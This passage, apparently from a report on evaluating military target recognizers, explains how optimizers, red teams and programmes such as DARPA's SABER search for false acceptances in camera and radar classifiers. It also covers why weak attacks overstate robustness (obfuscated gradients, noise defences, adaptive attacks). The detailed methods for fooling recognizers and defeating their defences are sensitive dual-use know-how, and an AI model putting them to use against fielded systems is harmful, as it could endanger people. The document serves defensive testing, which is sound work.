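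For each vehicle, an optimizer searched for an arrangement of four reflectors that raised the recognizer's average error over many viewing angles. The main recognizer was AConvNet, a small network designed for SAR, which had labelled 99.6% of its test images correctly. It mislabelled 69.1% of the images it had previously got right when the optimized arrangements were added, but only 7.4% with random arrangements that covered the same range of directions. The errors therefore depended on how the reflectors were arranged, not only on the presence of bright clutter near the vehicle, and testing only random arrangements would have made the recognizer look far safer than it was.

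The study also shows why averaging over viewing angles matters. A search using a single reflector and one known viewing angle succeeded 99.2% of the time at that angle, but 47.3% of the time over all angles within 45 degrees of the expected one. For the four-reflector search, averaging over views 10 degrees apart gave the 69.1% success rate, while averaging over views 90 degrees apart gave 37.0%.

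Arrangements found on AConvNet worked even better on AlexNet, at 76.9%, but most other pairs of networks showed a drop.

These results bear only indirectly on unknown inputs, because the vehicles belonged to known classes, the recognizers could not reject an image, and any wrong label counted as a success. With a rejection threshold, some of those wrong labels would have become false rejections. The study is good evidence that a search over a few physical quantities can find errors in a radar recognizer, but it doesn't test whether such a search could get an unknown vehicle, such as a tractor, accepted as a launcher.

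The percentages also depend on assumptions. MSTAR images have no absolute brightness scale, so Lemeire and colleagues chose the strength of the reflectors' echoes, setting the peak at half the average maximum brightness of the vehicles. They ignored both shadows and the echoes that bounce between vehicle and reflector. All the MSTAR images of a given class show the same physical scene, so the results might differ for another vehicle of the same type on other ground. Lemeire and colleagues also say that nobody has validated this kind of attack in flight.

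### How many renderings each optimizer needs

Random sampling is the simplest search, and the number of renderings it needs depends on how common the errors are. If the recognizer wrongly accepts 1% of the scenes in the search set, 300 random renderings have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If it wrongly accepts 0.1%, the same chance takes 3,000. Random sampling can't get stuck in one part of the search set, and its results can also be used to estimate a failure rate if the scenes are drawn in realistic proportions.

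Other methods use earlier scores to choose the next scene:

- Finite differences work as they do for pixels, with two renderings per setting for each step.
- A differentiable renderer makes it possible to calculate the gradient from a single rendering, but this also needs white-box access to the recognizer.
- Evolutionary search mutates the best scenes so far, as in the search for fooling images, and can also combine them.
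- Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the scores so far. It then renders the scene where the model predicts a high score or is very uncertain.

Alcorn and colleagues compared how well three of these methods reach a chosen wrong label. Lemeire and colleagues compared Bayesian optimization with three evolutionary or population-based methods. The counts below for the pose experiments are based on their description of the procedure and include 300 random renderings to find a starting point.

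| Experiment | Method | Scenes tried per search | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose of a 3D object | random search | about 400 | 78% |
| Pose of a 3D object | finite differences | about 2,100 | 92% |
| Pose of a 3D object | differentiable renderer | about 400 | 32% |
| SAR reflectors | Bayesian optimization | 2,400 | 35.0% |
| SAR reflectors | particle swarm | 2,400 | 48.1% |
| SAR reflectors | differential evolution | 2,400 | 48.6% |
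| SAR reflectors | genetic algorithm | 2,400 | 63.6% |

The success rates in the pose and radar experiments aren't comparable, because success meant reaching a chosen wrong label in the pose experiments and causing any wrong label in the radar ones. The pose figure is also a median over objects and labels.

Finite differences did better than random search but used about five times as many renderings. Random search might have come much closer with the same number. The differentiable renderer did worst because its gradients were surprisingly noisy. It also produced lower-quality images and ran several orders of magnitude slower than the ordinary renderer, so the search was slow even with few renderings. It was an early design, so this result is weak evidence about newer ones.

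Bayesian optimization came last in the radar experiment, despite its reputation for needing few trials. Lemeire and colleagues suggest that its statistical model fitted the problem poorly. The experiment covered only one problem, with 13 settings to choose, and they later tuned only the genetic algorithm, which then reached the 69.1%. Bayesian optimization may still be the better choice when testers can run only fifty trials.

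The radar searches also required many more images than arrangements, because each arrangement had to be scored from many angles. With views 10 degrees apart at two radar elevations, that makes 72 images per arrangement, or about 173,000 for one search.

For a vehicle recognizer, a reasonable plan would be to generate the first few hundred renderings at random and then start an evolutionary search from the best of them. Testers should report the total number of renderings, including those from failed runs. Otherwise a buyer can't tell whether a recognizer resisted 400 attempts or 400,000.

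### From simulation to measurement

A high score in a simulator only predicts a high score with the real sensor. Testers can check this prediction in stages, each costing more per scene and covering fewer scenes than the one before.

The cheapest physical check is a scale model. For a camera, testers can photograph a model harvester at the angle and in the light that the search found. For radar, they have to shorten the wavelength by the same factor as the model, so that the vehicle stays the same number of wavelengths long. To reproduce a 9.6 GHz radar measurement at one-tenth scale, they need a 96 GHz radar. Measuring a model captures echoes that bounce between several surfaces, which simulators often simplify, but the model's materials may reflect differently at the higher frequency.

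The next stage is to measure the real machine on a test range. Testers can put a harvester on a turntable in front of a fixed radar and record it from every heading. These recordings capture the effects of paint, glass, rubber and dents, which the 3D model only approximates. The turntable test leaves out aircraft motion, mud and nearby trees, so the last stage is to fly the actual sensor over the harvester in a field.

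For example, testers might render 10,000 scenes, try the 40 best with scale models, measure ten on a range and fly over three. They should also measure some scenes that the simulator predicted the recognizer would reject. If they measure only the predicted errors, they can discover that the simulator predicts errors that don't occur, but not that it misses errors that do. Missing errors is the more dangerous fault, and a formal accreditation review might not reveal it.

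Alcorn and colleagues partly checked this by finding internet photographs that the network had mislabelled and reproducing the poses with their 3D models. The check shows that such errors occur in real photographs, but it did not measure what share of the errors found in a simulator would also occur in them.

### Human red teams

Someone still has to choose the 3D models, because a search over a million poses of a harvester won't reveal that the recognizer accepts mobile cranes. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), citing the US standards agency NIST, defines a red team as a group authorized to emulate a potential adversary's attacks in order to improve security. A team looking for false acceptances has to cover more than that, because ordinary traffic can cause them without an adversary.

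A good team would start from the target and the sensor. If the known class is a launcher 12 metres long and the radar has 30-centimetre pixels, the launcher is about 40 pixels long and its tubes are only a few pixels wide. The team would look for civilian vehicles of similar length with something long and metallic on top, such as cranes, concrete pumps and timber trucks. For a thermal camera, the positions of the engine and exhaust would matter more. Two vehicles that look nothing alike to a camera may be hard to tell apart in radar, so people who know only how vehicles look in photographs would choose the wrong objects.

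People can also draw on knowledge that isn't in any dataset, such as which farm machines are common in a region or how local drivers load their trucks. But they are likely to miss errors that make no sense to a person, like the park bench that DASH found when it searched for false sightings of a dam. The two approaches work well together, with people choosing the objects and an optimizer searching the poses, distances and backgrounds.

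The team should write down its predictions and reasons before the test, and keep a record of the objects that the recognizer rejected. Twelve accepted objects out of 15 tried would be a very different result from 12 out of 600. These records also show whether the team understands the recognizer. If the recognizer accepts the team's confident guesses no more often than vehicles picked at random, the team may have found few errors because it doesn't know where to look.

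### SABER

SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is the largest public effort to build such a team for military AI. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) runs it and asked for proposals in March 2025. According to DARPA's *SABER* page, nobody had practically demonstrated attacks on AI in operational settings, and the security risks of fielded systems remained largely unknown. DARPA wants to create a red team and a repeatable process that the rest of the defence department can copy.

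*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a briefing to potential contractors by programme manager Nathaniel Bastian (2025), describes two nine-month exercises, one with an autonomous ground vehicle and one with an autonomous drone. The ground vehicle may carry cameras, thermal imagers, lidar and radar, and the drone a camera and perhaps a thermal imager. In each exercise, the team runs experiments at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9, and can combine physical objects, attacks on the AI model, hacking and electronic warfare.

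The team won't always know much about its target. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says that the experiments will compare white-box, gray-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access. Gray-box presumably means partial knowledge of the internals, and hidden-box presumably means less access than black-box. The comparison is useful because a buyer can learn from it how much of a weakness depends on inside information. The team also has to deal with several sensors at once, so some attacks that would easily fool a single camera won't work.

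SABER scores the red team with the formula

R = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

where P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the normalized time and cost of producing the attack, and the three weights add up to one. Suppose the weights are equal. A team that halves the ground vehicle's speed, with T = 0.4 and C = 0.3, gets R = 2.5. A team that has no effect at all, so that P = 1, but works very cheaply, with T and C both at 0.1, also gets 2.5. DARPA can avoid this by giving P most of the weight, but a buyer should ask for P, T and C separately.

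The programme's measures also don't isolate false acceptances, because the ground exercise measures average speed and the drone exercise measures completed missions. A ground vehicle might slow down because it detects an obstacle that isn't there or because it has lost track of its position. A recognizer test based on SABER would need its own measure, such as the number of different unlisted objects that a team of a given size gets the recognizer to accept in a week.

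SABER also tests the system around the model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian argues that earlier work focused too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings. A recognizer could reject every harvester on a test bench and then accept some as targets in the field because the data link compresses the images.

The work started later than the 2025 announcements suggest. HigherGov's contract record *HR001126CE029* dates Lockheed Martin's award of up to $4.7 million to February 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems the same month. The software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May to develop physical-world attack techniques and take part in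 field tests.

The plan allows four months of preparation before the ground exercise. If preparation began in February, the exercise would run from about June 2026 to early 2027. DARPA does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026. Few may become public later, because the programme is classified Secret and its researchers need DARPA's approval before they submit a paper.

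## Checking that an accepted input is a real error

When a search finds an image labeled "harvester" that the recognizer accepted as a missile launcher, the image may contain a real launcher, or it may be unrecognizable. Such bad labels can be rare in a collection of test images but common among a search's results, because the search selects images with high "launcher" scores, and images that contain real launchers tend to score high.

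Suppose testers have 10,000 images labelled as unknown, and 50 of them (0.5%) actually contain a vehicle on the recognizer's list. The recognizer accepts 95% of listed vehicles, so it accepts about 48 of the 50. It also accepts 0.5% of the true unknowns, which adds another 50 images. Almost half of its apparent errors are then correct answers. If q is the share of bad labels in the collection, a the rate at which the recognizer accepts known objects and b its true rate of false acceptance, the share of bad labels among the accepted images is

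q·a / (q·a + (1 − q)·b)

This share grows as the recognizer improves. If b falls to 0.05%, the recognizer makes only five real errors, and nine in ten accepted images are mislabeled.

### Known objects in test sets of unknowns

Standard research datasets have this fault on a large scale. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the sets that researchers commonly use as unknowns for ImageNet classifiers. The share that contained an object from an ImageNet class ranged from 2.5% in a set of plants to 59.5% in Places, a set of scenes.

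Some of these images came from whole classes that overlapped with the list, such as "hayfield" when "hay" is an ImageNet class. Others also showed a listed object, such as a plate next to a table knife. A military test set could have the same faults, for example by including a listed tank under its export name or a harvester with a listed launcher parked behind it.

In Species, one of the sets, 57% of the images contained known objects despite being labeled unknown. Among the images that a strong detector "wrongly" accepted, the share was more than 85%. Removing the mislabeled images cut the measured false acceptance rate by more than half in some cases. The bad labels also penalized better models. A vision transformer was marked wrong for recognizing a pole beside a desert road, while a weaker network was marked right because it missed the pole.

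*COSTARR* (2025) partly confirmed the finding for Places. It examined photographs that one detector accepted and another rejected, and found objects that also appeared in the training images.

Bitterwolf and colleagues then built a cleaner test set, NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They checked every image themselves and dropped the unclear ones. Many errors were real. The best detector still accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the network often mistook for sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which it confused with bagels.

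Even expert labels of "none of these" can be unreliable. A project described in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, and its annotators marked 474 as containing no listed object. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) re-examined those 474 images in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. They confirmed the label for 43%, found a listed object in 42% and could not decide on the remaining 15%.

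Analysts should do better with ten vehicle types than with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, some of which are closely related species. But the 474 images resemble search results in an important way, because somebody had originally taken each of them for a listed class.

### Five questions about each result

Testers can check an accepted input by asking these questions in order:

1. Is the object truly off the list?
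2. Could the sensor have produced this image?
3. Does the recognizer still accept the object after a small change of view?
4. Does it accept a real, measured object of the same kind?
5. Would the error matter to the mission?

Answering the first three questions takes fairly few resources, so they can remove most bad results before anyone books a test range. The mission question comes last because commanders can't weigh an error until they know it is real and how easily it recurs.

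### Is the object off the list?

In a simulator, the 3D model determines what the object is. For photographs and generated images, an object detector can screen them first, but people who know the vehicles should decide what they show.

Rozumnyi and colleagues used a procedure that a military programme could copy. Two trained annotators judged each image separately, using a language model's description, a reverse image search and a list of similar-looking classes. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and they gave the image a verdict only if all three agreed.

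Analysts shouldn't see the recognizer's answer before judging an input themselves, because a label such as "launcher, 0.97" may lead them to find a launcher in a blurred shape. *VLTest* (2026) applies the same rule to an automatic judge, a vision-language model that isn't given the tested model's output. The judge compares each altered input with the original and classifies the correct answer as preserved, changed or impossible to give. It may also abstain.

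Bitterwolf and colleagues looked at a network's top five guesses to help them remember 1,000 classes. For ten vehicles, a card of reference images would serve the same purpose with less risk of bias.

Analysts can still miss a small or half-hidden tank. Testers can measure how often this happens by mixing images with known contents into the queue. If the analysts overlook five of 100 tanks in those images, some of the images they confirmed as errors probably contain tanks too.

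The training data also needs to be checked for examples of the supposedly unknown class. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark that treated a class as unknown although its images were still in the training data. If a developer's "launcher" folder contains a few mislabelled cranes, accepting a crane is still an error for the user, but the remedy is to correct the folder.

### Could the sensor have produced the image?

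*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) reports the first comparison of automatic and human checks on several test generators. Five generators created images that fooled classifiers of handwritten digits, house numbers and ImageNet photographs. Two automatic validators and 220 crowd workers then judged the images.

Each validator was a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds images less accurately when they differ from its training data, so it labels an image invalid if the copy differs greatly from the original. The validators passed 84% of the generated images, and their results matched human judgments 78% of the time.

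The validators rejected some valid images and accepted some invalid ones. One generator changed the black background of handwritten digits, and the validators passed only 35% of its images, although people could read 81% of the ones they agreed on. On ImageNet, the validators passed every image. Two human assessors agreed on ten images from one generator and rejected four of them, saying they showed no real object. The validators had learned what textures and edges look like, and these images had ordinary textures in meaningless arrangements.

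Valid images often had the wrong label. On house numbers, only 38% of the valid images still showed the digit that the generator had started from. For one generator it was 9%, so the classifier's "errors" were mostly correct readings of a new digit. In a search for unknowns, the equivalent is an image that started as a harvester but now shows a realistic launcher. A realism test would pass this image, so testers also need the identity check.

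Riccio and Tonella's definition of validity doesn't suit unknown inputs. They call an input valid if an expert can confidently give it a label from the classifier's own domain, so a car is an invalid input for an animal classifier. By that standard, every harvester is invalid for a recognizer of tanks and launchers. They also trained their validators on the classifier's training data, and a validator trained only on the ten known vehicles may discard the objects the search is meant to find. Testers should train theirs on a wide range of images from the sensor, including civilian vehicles and empty ground.

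The share of usable results varies widely between tasks. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) searched the codes of several image generators for pictures that fooled a classifier. In one search on house numbers, a diffusion model produced 95 such pictures. Two assessors agreed that 22 showed a digit, and only four still showed the original one. The same kind of search on photographs of pizza produced 73 pictures, all of them valid, and 63 still showed pizza.

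Newer work shows that search design also matters. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), people accepted 11 of 25 digit images (44%) from an unrestricted search. The share rose to 80% when the search stayed closer to typical images, though a narrower search also covers fewer unusual objects. In *DILLEMA* (2025), people found that 299 of 300 generated images kept their label. But those 300 were a random sample of everything the program generated, whereas Maryam and colleagues had people judge only the images that fooled the classifier. Some of the difference may therefore come from how the images were selected rather than from a better generator.

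Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, used a program that compares each altered image with its original on 13 measures of similarity. The program classifies the clear cases, sends some of the doubtful ones to a person, learns from the answers and repeats the process. The method's accuracy averaged 97% on a public dataset and on photographs of power-grid equipment with artificial snow, rain or fog. It needs an original image, so it suits altered photographs better than pictures generated from text.

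Testers shouldn't dismiss an accepted input because a person can't make sense of the image. Ghobari and colleagues counted a snow scene as invalid if even an expert couldn't see through the white-out. That is sensible for a test of fault detection, but a military sensor can record a white-out, and the recognizer should reject it. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested plain black, white and grey images because a blocked or broken camera can produce them. One network accepted all of them when its detector used distances between internal features.

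Sensor engineers can judge better than crowd workers whether a radar image is realistic, because they can check whether the shadow's length fits the radar's angle and whether the speckle and resolution match real recordings. But their models may not include every fault, so an image they call impossible may still occur, for example when a component overheats.

### Does the error recur?

A program can check small changes of view by rendering the object again from a few degrees to either side, with new sensor noise in case the first result depended on one noise pattern.

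Suppose the recognizer accepts one harvester in 90% of these variations and another in 5%, and the weapon system needs three acceptances in five frames. If the frames were independent, the first harvester would meet that requirement 99% of the time and the second about 0.1%. But neighbouring frames are similar, so a vehicle that stops at a bad angle may be accepted in all five. Testers should therefore record the second harvester as a narrow error instead of deleting it. The check can also give misleading results if the variations are unrealistic, for example if the program rotates a finished SAR image without moving its shadow correctly.

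Next, a test-range crew measures a real machine, such as a harvester. This check can fail because the crew usually has only one example. If the recognizer rejects that harvester, the simulator may have been wrong, or the harvester may differ from the simulated one in its roof, paint or the position of a pipe. Before withdrawing the finding, the crew should reproduce the simulated configuration as closely as possible. Archived recordings of other harvesters would also help.

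### Would the error matter?

Commanders, operators and lawyers have to judge the consequences of an error, which depend on where the system will work and what it does with a label. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from cars. A system that misreads an object in a child seat causes a false alarm, but one that misreads a driver's gaze may fail to notice that the driver isn't watching the road.

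Mistaking a snow groomer for a launcher may not matter in a desert, but the army may send the same recognizer to Norway two years later. Testers should therefore mark the error as irrelevant to the present mission and keep it on file. They also shouldn't judge an error only by how often the misidentified vehicle appears, since accepting a rare ambulance as a target may matter more than accepting a common tractor.

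### Vehicles that are hard to label

The identity check assumes that the list clearly includes or excludes every object. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that this was a problem even for animals. One ImageNet class combines the general word "orangutan" with the scientific name of the Bornean species, so they refused to treat a Sumatran orangutan as unknown. They could leave out such ambiguous cases, but a weapons tester can't, because the recognizer will still encounter vehicles that are just as ambiguous.

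Suppose a recognizer accepts a captured tank that its new owners have fitted with extra armour and their own markings. This is correct if the class is defined as a type of tank but wrong if it means "enemy tank", though the vehicle's shape may contain no evidence of who is driving it. The office that writes the requirements should decide what the class means, and intelligence analysts can decide whether the changes have made the vehicle a different type. For example, if the new owners have removed the turret and turned the tank into a recovery vehicle, it probably no longer belongs to the class. Deciding whether a tank is hostile is a job for the commander and other identification systems.

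Accepting an inflatable copy of a tank is a false acceptance, but if the copy is good enough, an expert with the same image would make the same mistake. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) separates inputs like this, to which experts could give several labels, from inputs unlike the training data. Sensor engineers can find out which kind of input the copy is by measuring it and the tank side by side. If the sensor's measurements of the two overlap, no threshold will reject all the copies and keep all the tanks, and the buyer may need a second sensor. The commander decides how much it matters if a missile is wasted on a decoy.

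A civilian truck on the same chassis as a missile launcher is a clearer case. If the listed class is the launcher, a truck without launch tubes is not on the list, and accepting it is an error that could kill the driver. It is still an error even if the developer can trace it to training images of launchers with their tubes under a tarpaulin, which look much like loaded trucks. The requirements office and the lawyers should decide whether covered launchers belong in the class, since including them may mean accepting covered trucks too.

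The programme should write down these rulings before the search begins, because a developer who has seen the results has an interest in calling unfavourable cases ambiguous. It can count any remaining disputes separately, for example by reporting 40 confirmed errors and 12 disputed ones.

### From 500 results to one failure mode

An optimizer that finds one weakness tends to return to it, so 500 accepted images may all have the same cause. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *CAFD*, warn that counting failures is therefore misleading when comparing test methods. They count groups of similar failures instead, with a method that Aghababaeyan and colleagues introduced in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021). A similar procedure for accepted vehicles would be:

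1. Remove near-copies, such as renderings of one scene that differ only in noise.
2. Run each remaining image through a separate network that turns it into a list of numbers describing its visual features.
3. Compress the lists, so that distances between images are easier to compare.
4. Use a density-based clustering algorithm, which forms groups where many images lie close together and leaves isolated ones ungrouped.
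5. Have an analyst look at a few images from each group and propose a cause.
6. Change the suspected cause and see whether the recognizer still accepts the object.

Attaoui and colleagues compared 99 versions of steps 2 to 4 on six tasks, most of them related to driving. They planted causes of failure, such as poor lighting, so they knew the right answers. With the best versions, about 94% of the images in a group had the same cause, and the groups covered about 97% of the causes. These versions also worked when a cause accounted for less than 10% of the failures.

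For step 5, Attaoui and colleagues asked participants to name the common cause from 5, 10 or 15 images. They report in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022) that five images were enough.

In the vehicle example, clustering might divide 500 accepted images into 240 harvesters facing left, 190 harvesters facing right, 60 mobile cranes and ten ungrouped images. The analyst notices a long horizontal tube on top of every vehicle in the three groups. The testers remove the tube from the 3D models and render the scenes again. If all the scores fall below the threshold, the three groups are one failure mode with 490 examples. If the recognizer still accepts the cranes, the cranes are a separate failure mode.

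Step 6 is needed because clustering algorithms group images by appearance, and images with the same cause can look different. "Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity" acknowledges that treating each group as a distinct fault is an approximation. The number of groups also depends on the algorithm's settings, so testers should settle on them before the search. Otherwise, a developer could choose settings that merge ten weaknesses into two.

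Step 2 is also harder with radar images, because the networks it uses were usually trained on photographs. When the images come from a simulator, testers can instead group them by scene settings, such as heading and the position of a pipe.

Testers should group the images before the range measurements, so that the crew can measure a few examples of each failure mode instead of 500 scenes. The ten leftover images need attention too, because the size of a group is not an error rate. Any of them could be the only sign of a weakness that the optimizer barely explored, so testers should run a short new search around each one.

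## What a search that finds nothing shows

Suppose testers run PGD on each of the 970 images that the invented recognizer rejected and find no change within the budget that gets any of them accepted. The testers then know only that this particular search failed, which is not enough for the vendor to conclude that the recognizer resists such changes.

For a single image, let L be the highest acceptance score the search found and M the true maximum of S(x) over the search set. L can't exceed M, because the search produced an image with score L. If L reaches the threshold τ, then M does too, and the search has proved a weakness, even if it was crude. If L stays below τ, M may or may not reach τ. To prove that the recognizer rejects everything in the set, testers need an upper bound U on M that is below τ, so that M ≤ U < τ.

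Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender has to show that no attack works, because an attacker needs only one. Their evidence, like most evidence on failed searches, comes from altered images of known classes that a network should still label correctly. In these errors the network mistakes one known class for another rather than accepting an unknown input, but the search methods are the same.

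### Gradients that vanish or mislead

A network with two pixels and two neurons is enough to defeat PGD. Both pixels have a value of 0.5, the perturbation budget is 0.1, and the network calculates

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 0.1)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁ − 0.1)

z = 20h₁ + 20h₂ − 3

The acceptance score is 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The first neuron responds when the left pixel is clearly brighter, and the second when the right pixel is. On the original image both neurons output zero, so z is −3 and the score is 5%. A tiny change to either pixel leaves both outputs at zero, so the gradient is zero. If PGD starts at the original image, it stays there however many steps it runs. But brightening the left pixel to 0.6 and darkening the right one to 0.4 raises the first neuron's output, h₁, to 0.1 and z to −1, for a score of 27%.

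Random starting points help because about one in four lands where a neuron is active, so ten restarts have a 94% chance of escaping the flat region. The chance may be much smaller in a network that takes thousands of pixels as input.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, explain why this problem is worse for unknown inputs. A network that classifies well is unlikely to be completely flat around images of known classes, but developers deliberately train it to give the same low confidence everywhere around unknown images, where every neuron in a layer may output zero. On networks for handwritten digits, starting the search with large random changes moved images into flat regions. The researchers had to start the search close to the original image or increase its contrast, and they also started from the best images found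 on other networks. Without the images from other networks, one network would have looked much more robust than it was.

Meinke and colleagues found that ATOM, the method that trains on the harder web images, was much less robust than its developers had reported. The developers gave an AUROC of 88.9% under attack on CIFAR-10. Meinke and colleagues combined several versions of PGD, varied the starting points and added a black-box search with 5,000 queries per image. With a budget of 0.01, a version of ATOM they retrained themselves had an AUROC of only 20% to 24% on three sets of photographs, and they say the developers' own models did even worse.

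Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences that leave a search without a useful direction. Such a defence may include a step with no proper gradient, such as rounding, add randomness, or use a computation so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes. They found that seven of the nine defences they examined from a leading 2018 conference depended on this effect, and they broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

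When a step has no usable gradient, the search runs the real system forwards but uses a smooth approximation of that step to calculate the gradient. For example, a vendor's software might remove noise before recognition. The cleaned input looks much like the original, so the search can calculate the gradient as if the cleaning step did nothing.

Developers can hide gradients by accident. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence that took the exponential of a number and then its logarithm. The two operations cancel mathematically, but they made the gradients numerically unstable, and the defence failed once Tramèr and colleagues removed them. Another defence deliberately made the network's output jump after tiny changes to the input. Its developers reported 50% accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out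 the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image at each step of their attack, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

### Defences that add noise

A recognizer that adds random noise to its input has a slightly different gradient every time it runs. Attackers usually handle this with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws before each step. Tramèr and colleagues tested one defence that discards random pixels and reconstructs the image. Its accuracy was 35% under PGD with a single draw per step, and 15% when the attack averaged over 40 draws per step.

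The averaging has to happen during the search. One defence blends each input with other images. Its developers tested it by running several separate attacks and averaging the finished changes, which left accuracy at 57%. Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in every step of their attack and reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the network scored under attack without the defence.

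Averaging also isn't enough if the search has the wrong objective. One detector assumes that altered images are less stable, so it adds noise to an image and rejects it if the class scores change too much. Its developers, who had tried PGD with EOT, reported that it caught 71.4% of altered images with a budget of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that PGD produced images that were classified with abnormally high confidence, which made them easy to catch. They instead altered each image until its class scores matched those of an ordinary photograph from another class. The detector then caught 17% of the altered images, and none once they added EOT.

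### Too few steps and the wrong score

A search may find nothing because it stopped too early. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a group of networks that vote on the label, starting from the developers' own code. The table shows the accuracy that remained after each improvement to the search.

| Search | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Developers' original PGD | 48% |
| Step size tripled | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
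| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three runs per image | 7% |
| A different method on the remaining images | 5% |
| That method repeated | 0% |

Running PGD for more than 250 steps made no further difference, so a tester might have concluded that the network's worst-case accuracy was 10%, even though PGD had missed some errors.

A search can also run long enough but fail because it raises the wrong score. This can happen even when the search targets the rejection score, as *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) recommends. One defence has a separate detector for each class and uses only the detector for the class that the network predicts. Its developers' attack raised whichever incorrect class's detector had the highest score, even if the system would not use that detector. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one class at a time, first changing the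 predicted label to that class and then raising its detector's score. The share of altered images that the system handled correctly fell from 30% to 11%. A recognizer that labels an image first and then checks it against that class has the same structure.

Tramèr and colleagues weakened all 13 defences they examined, although nearly all the developers had run attacks designed for their own defence. They concluded that nobody can automate such attacks, because each defence needs its own. Borji's 2026 experiment supports this conclusion, since the feature-distance detector failed only when the search targeted it.

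### How strong were the attacks on ROSS?

ROSS, a defence that takes the median score over 25 noisy copies of an image, seems to need a specially designed search. Stoica and colleagues ran plain PGD on the underlying score, ignoring the noise and the median. They also ran one EOT attack on ROSS itself, with five noisy samples and a budget of 4/255. The EOT attack did less damage than the plain one, leaving the AUROC about 3 points higher.

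They argue that this is to be expected because ROSS adds fairly little noise, so the underlying score's gradient already points in a good direction, and averaging over a few noisy samples makes the gradient less precise. This is plausible, and the plain attack clearly had some effect, since it did a lot of damage at larger budgets.

Tramèr and colleagues, however, consider it a warning sign when an attack tailored to a defence does no better than one that ignores it. A tailored search that started from the plain attack's best image and kept only improvements couldn't do worse than the plain attack. Five samples is also few compared with the 40 that worked against the pixel-discarding defence. Stronger tests would average over many more samples, aim directly at the median, and try to match the scores that noisy copies of a known image receive.

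Stoica and colleagues also report that black-box searches could not reliably defeat ROSS with budgets up to 8/255, but they give no figures. The published AUROCs under attack are therefore best read as upper limits on ROSS's worst-case performance. This matters most at small budgets, where ROSS looks useful, because a better search could greatly reduce the 78.8% reported at 2/255. The 54.3% reported at 8/255 is already close to chance.

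### Signs of an adequate search

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs that a search is failing for reasons unrelated to the recognizer's strength:

- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with an unlimited budget succeeds less than 100% of the time.
- Random sampling finds errors that the gradient search missed.
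- A much larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.

Searching with an unlimited budget is a particularly good check because an image that the recognizer accepts certainly exists. PGD failed this check against the calibrated classifier in the 2019 experiments. In a simulator, testers can run a similar check by adding a listed launcher to the set of 3D models and confirming that the optimizer finds it.

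Passing all five checks doesn't prove a search is good. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that researchers had begun to treat the list as sufficient, although it misses some cases of hidden gradients. They are especially concerned about defences that add noise.

Testers can get further evidence by strengthening the search and checking whether the result changes. Against the defence with separate detectors, Tramèr and colleagues doubled the number of steps to 200 and used ten restarts, which lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. The defence was also simple, with no obvious reason for its gradients to be misleading. The researchers thought a much better attack was unlikely but said they couldn't rule one out.

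A search that finds nothing is also stronger evidence if it uses methods that work differently. Three variants of PGD may all get stuck in the same place, so it means little if they all fail. It means more if PGD, a black-box search and a method that starts from an accepted image and works back toward the original all fail. A failed search on a stand-in model is much weaker evidence than one on the recognizer itself. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best attacks carried over from another network typically succeed less than half the time.

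Another option is to plant weaknesses in a copy of the recognizer. One team could secretly retrain the copy to accept harvesters that carry a faint pattern, or harvesters seen from headings between 140 and 145 degrees. A second team then runs the search on the copy without knowing what to look for. If it finds only two of ten planted weaknesses, its failure to find any in the original is very weak evidence that none exist. The evidence is stronger if it finds nine, though natural weaknesses may be harder to find than planted ones. The copy has to keep the vendor's noise filters and rejection code, because these may hide the gradients.

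### Calculating an upper bound

Interval bound propagation (IBP) calculates an upper bound without searching. It replaces each pixel value with the range of values the budget allows, then calculates the range of every neuron, layer by layer. To get a neuron's largest possible value, it uses the top of the range for inputs with positive weights and the bottom for inputs with negative weights:

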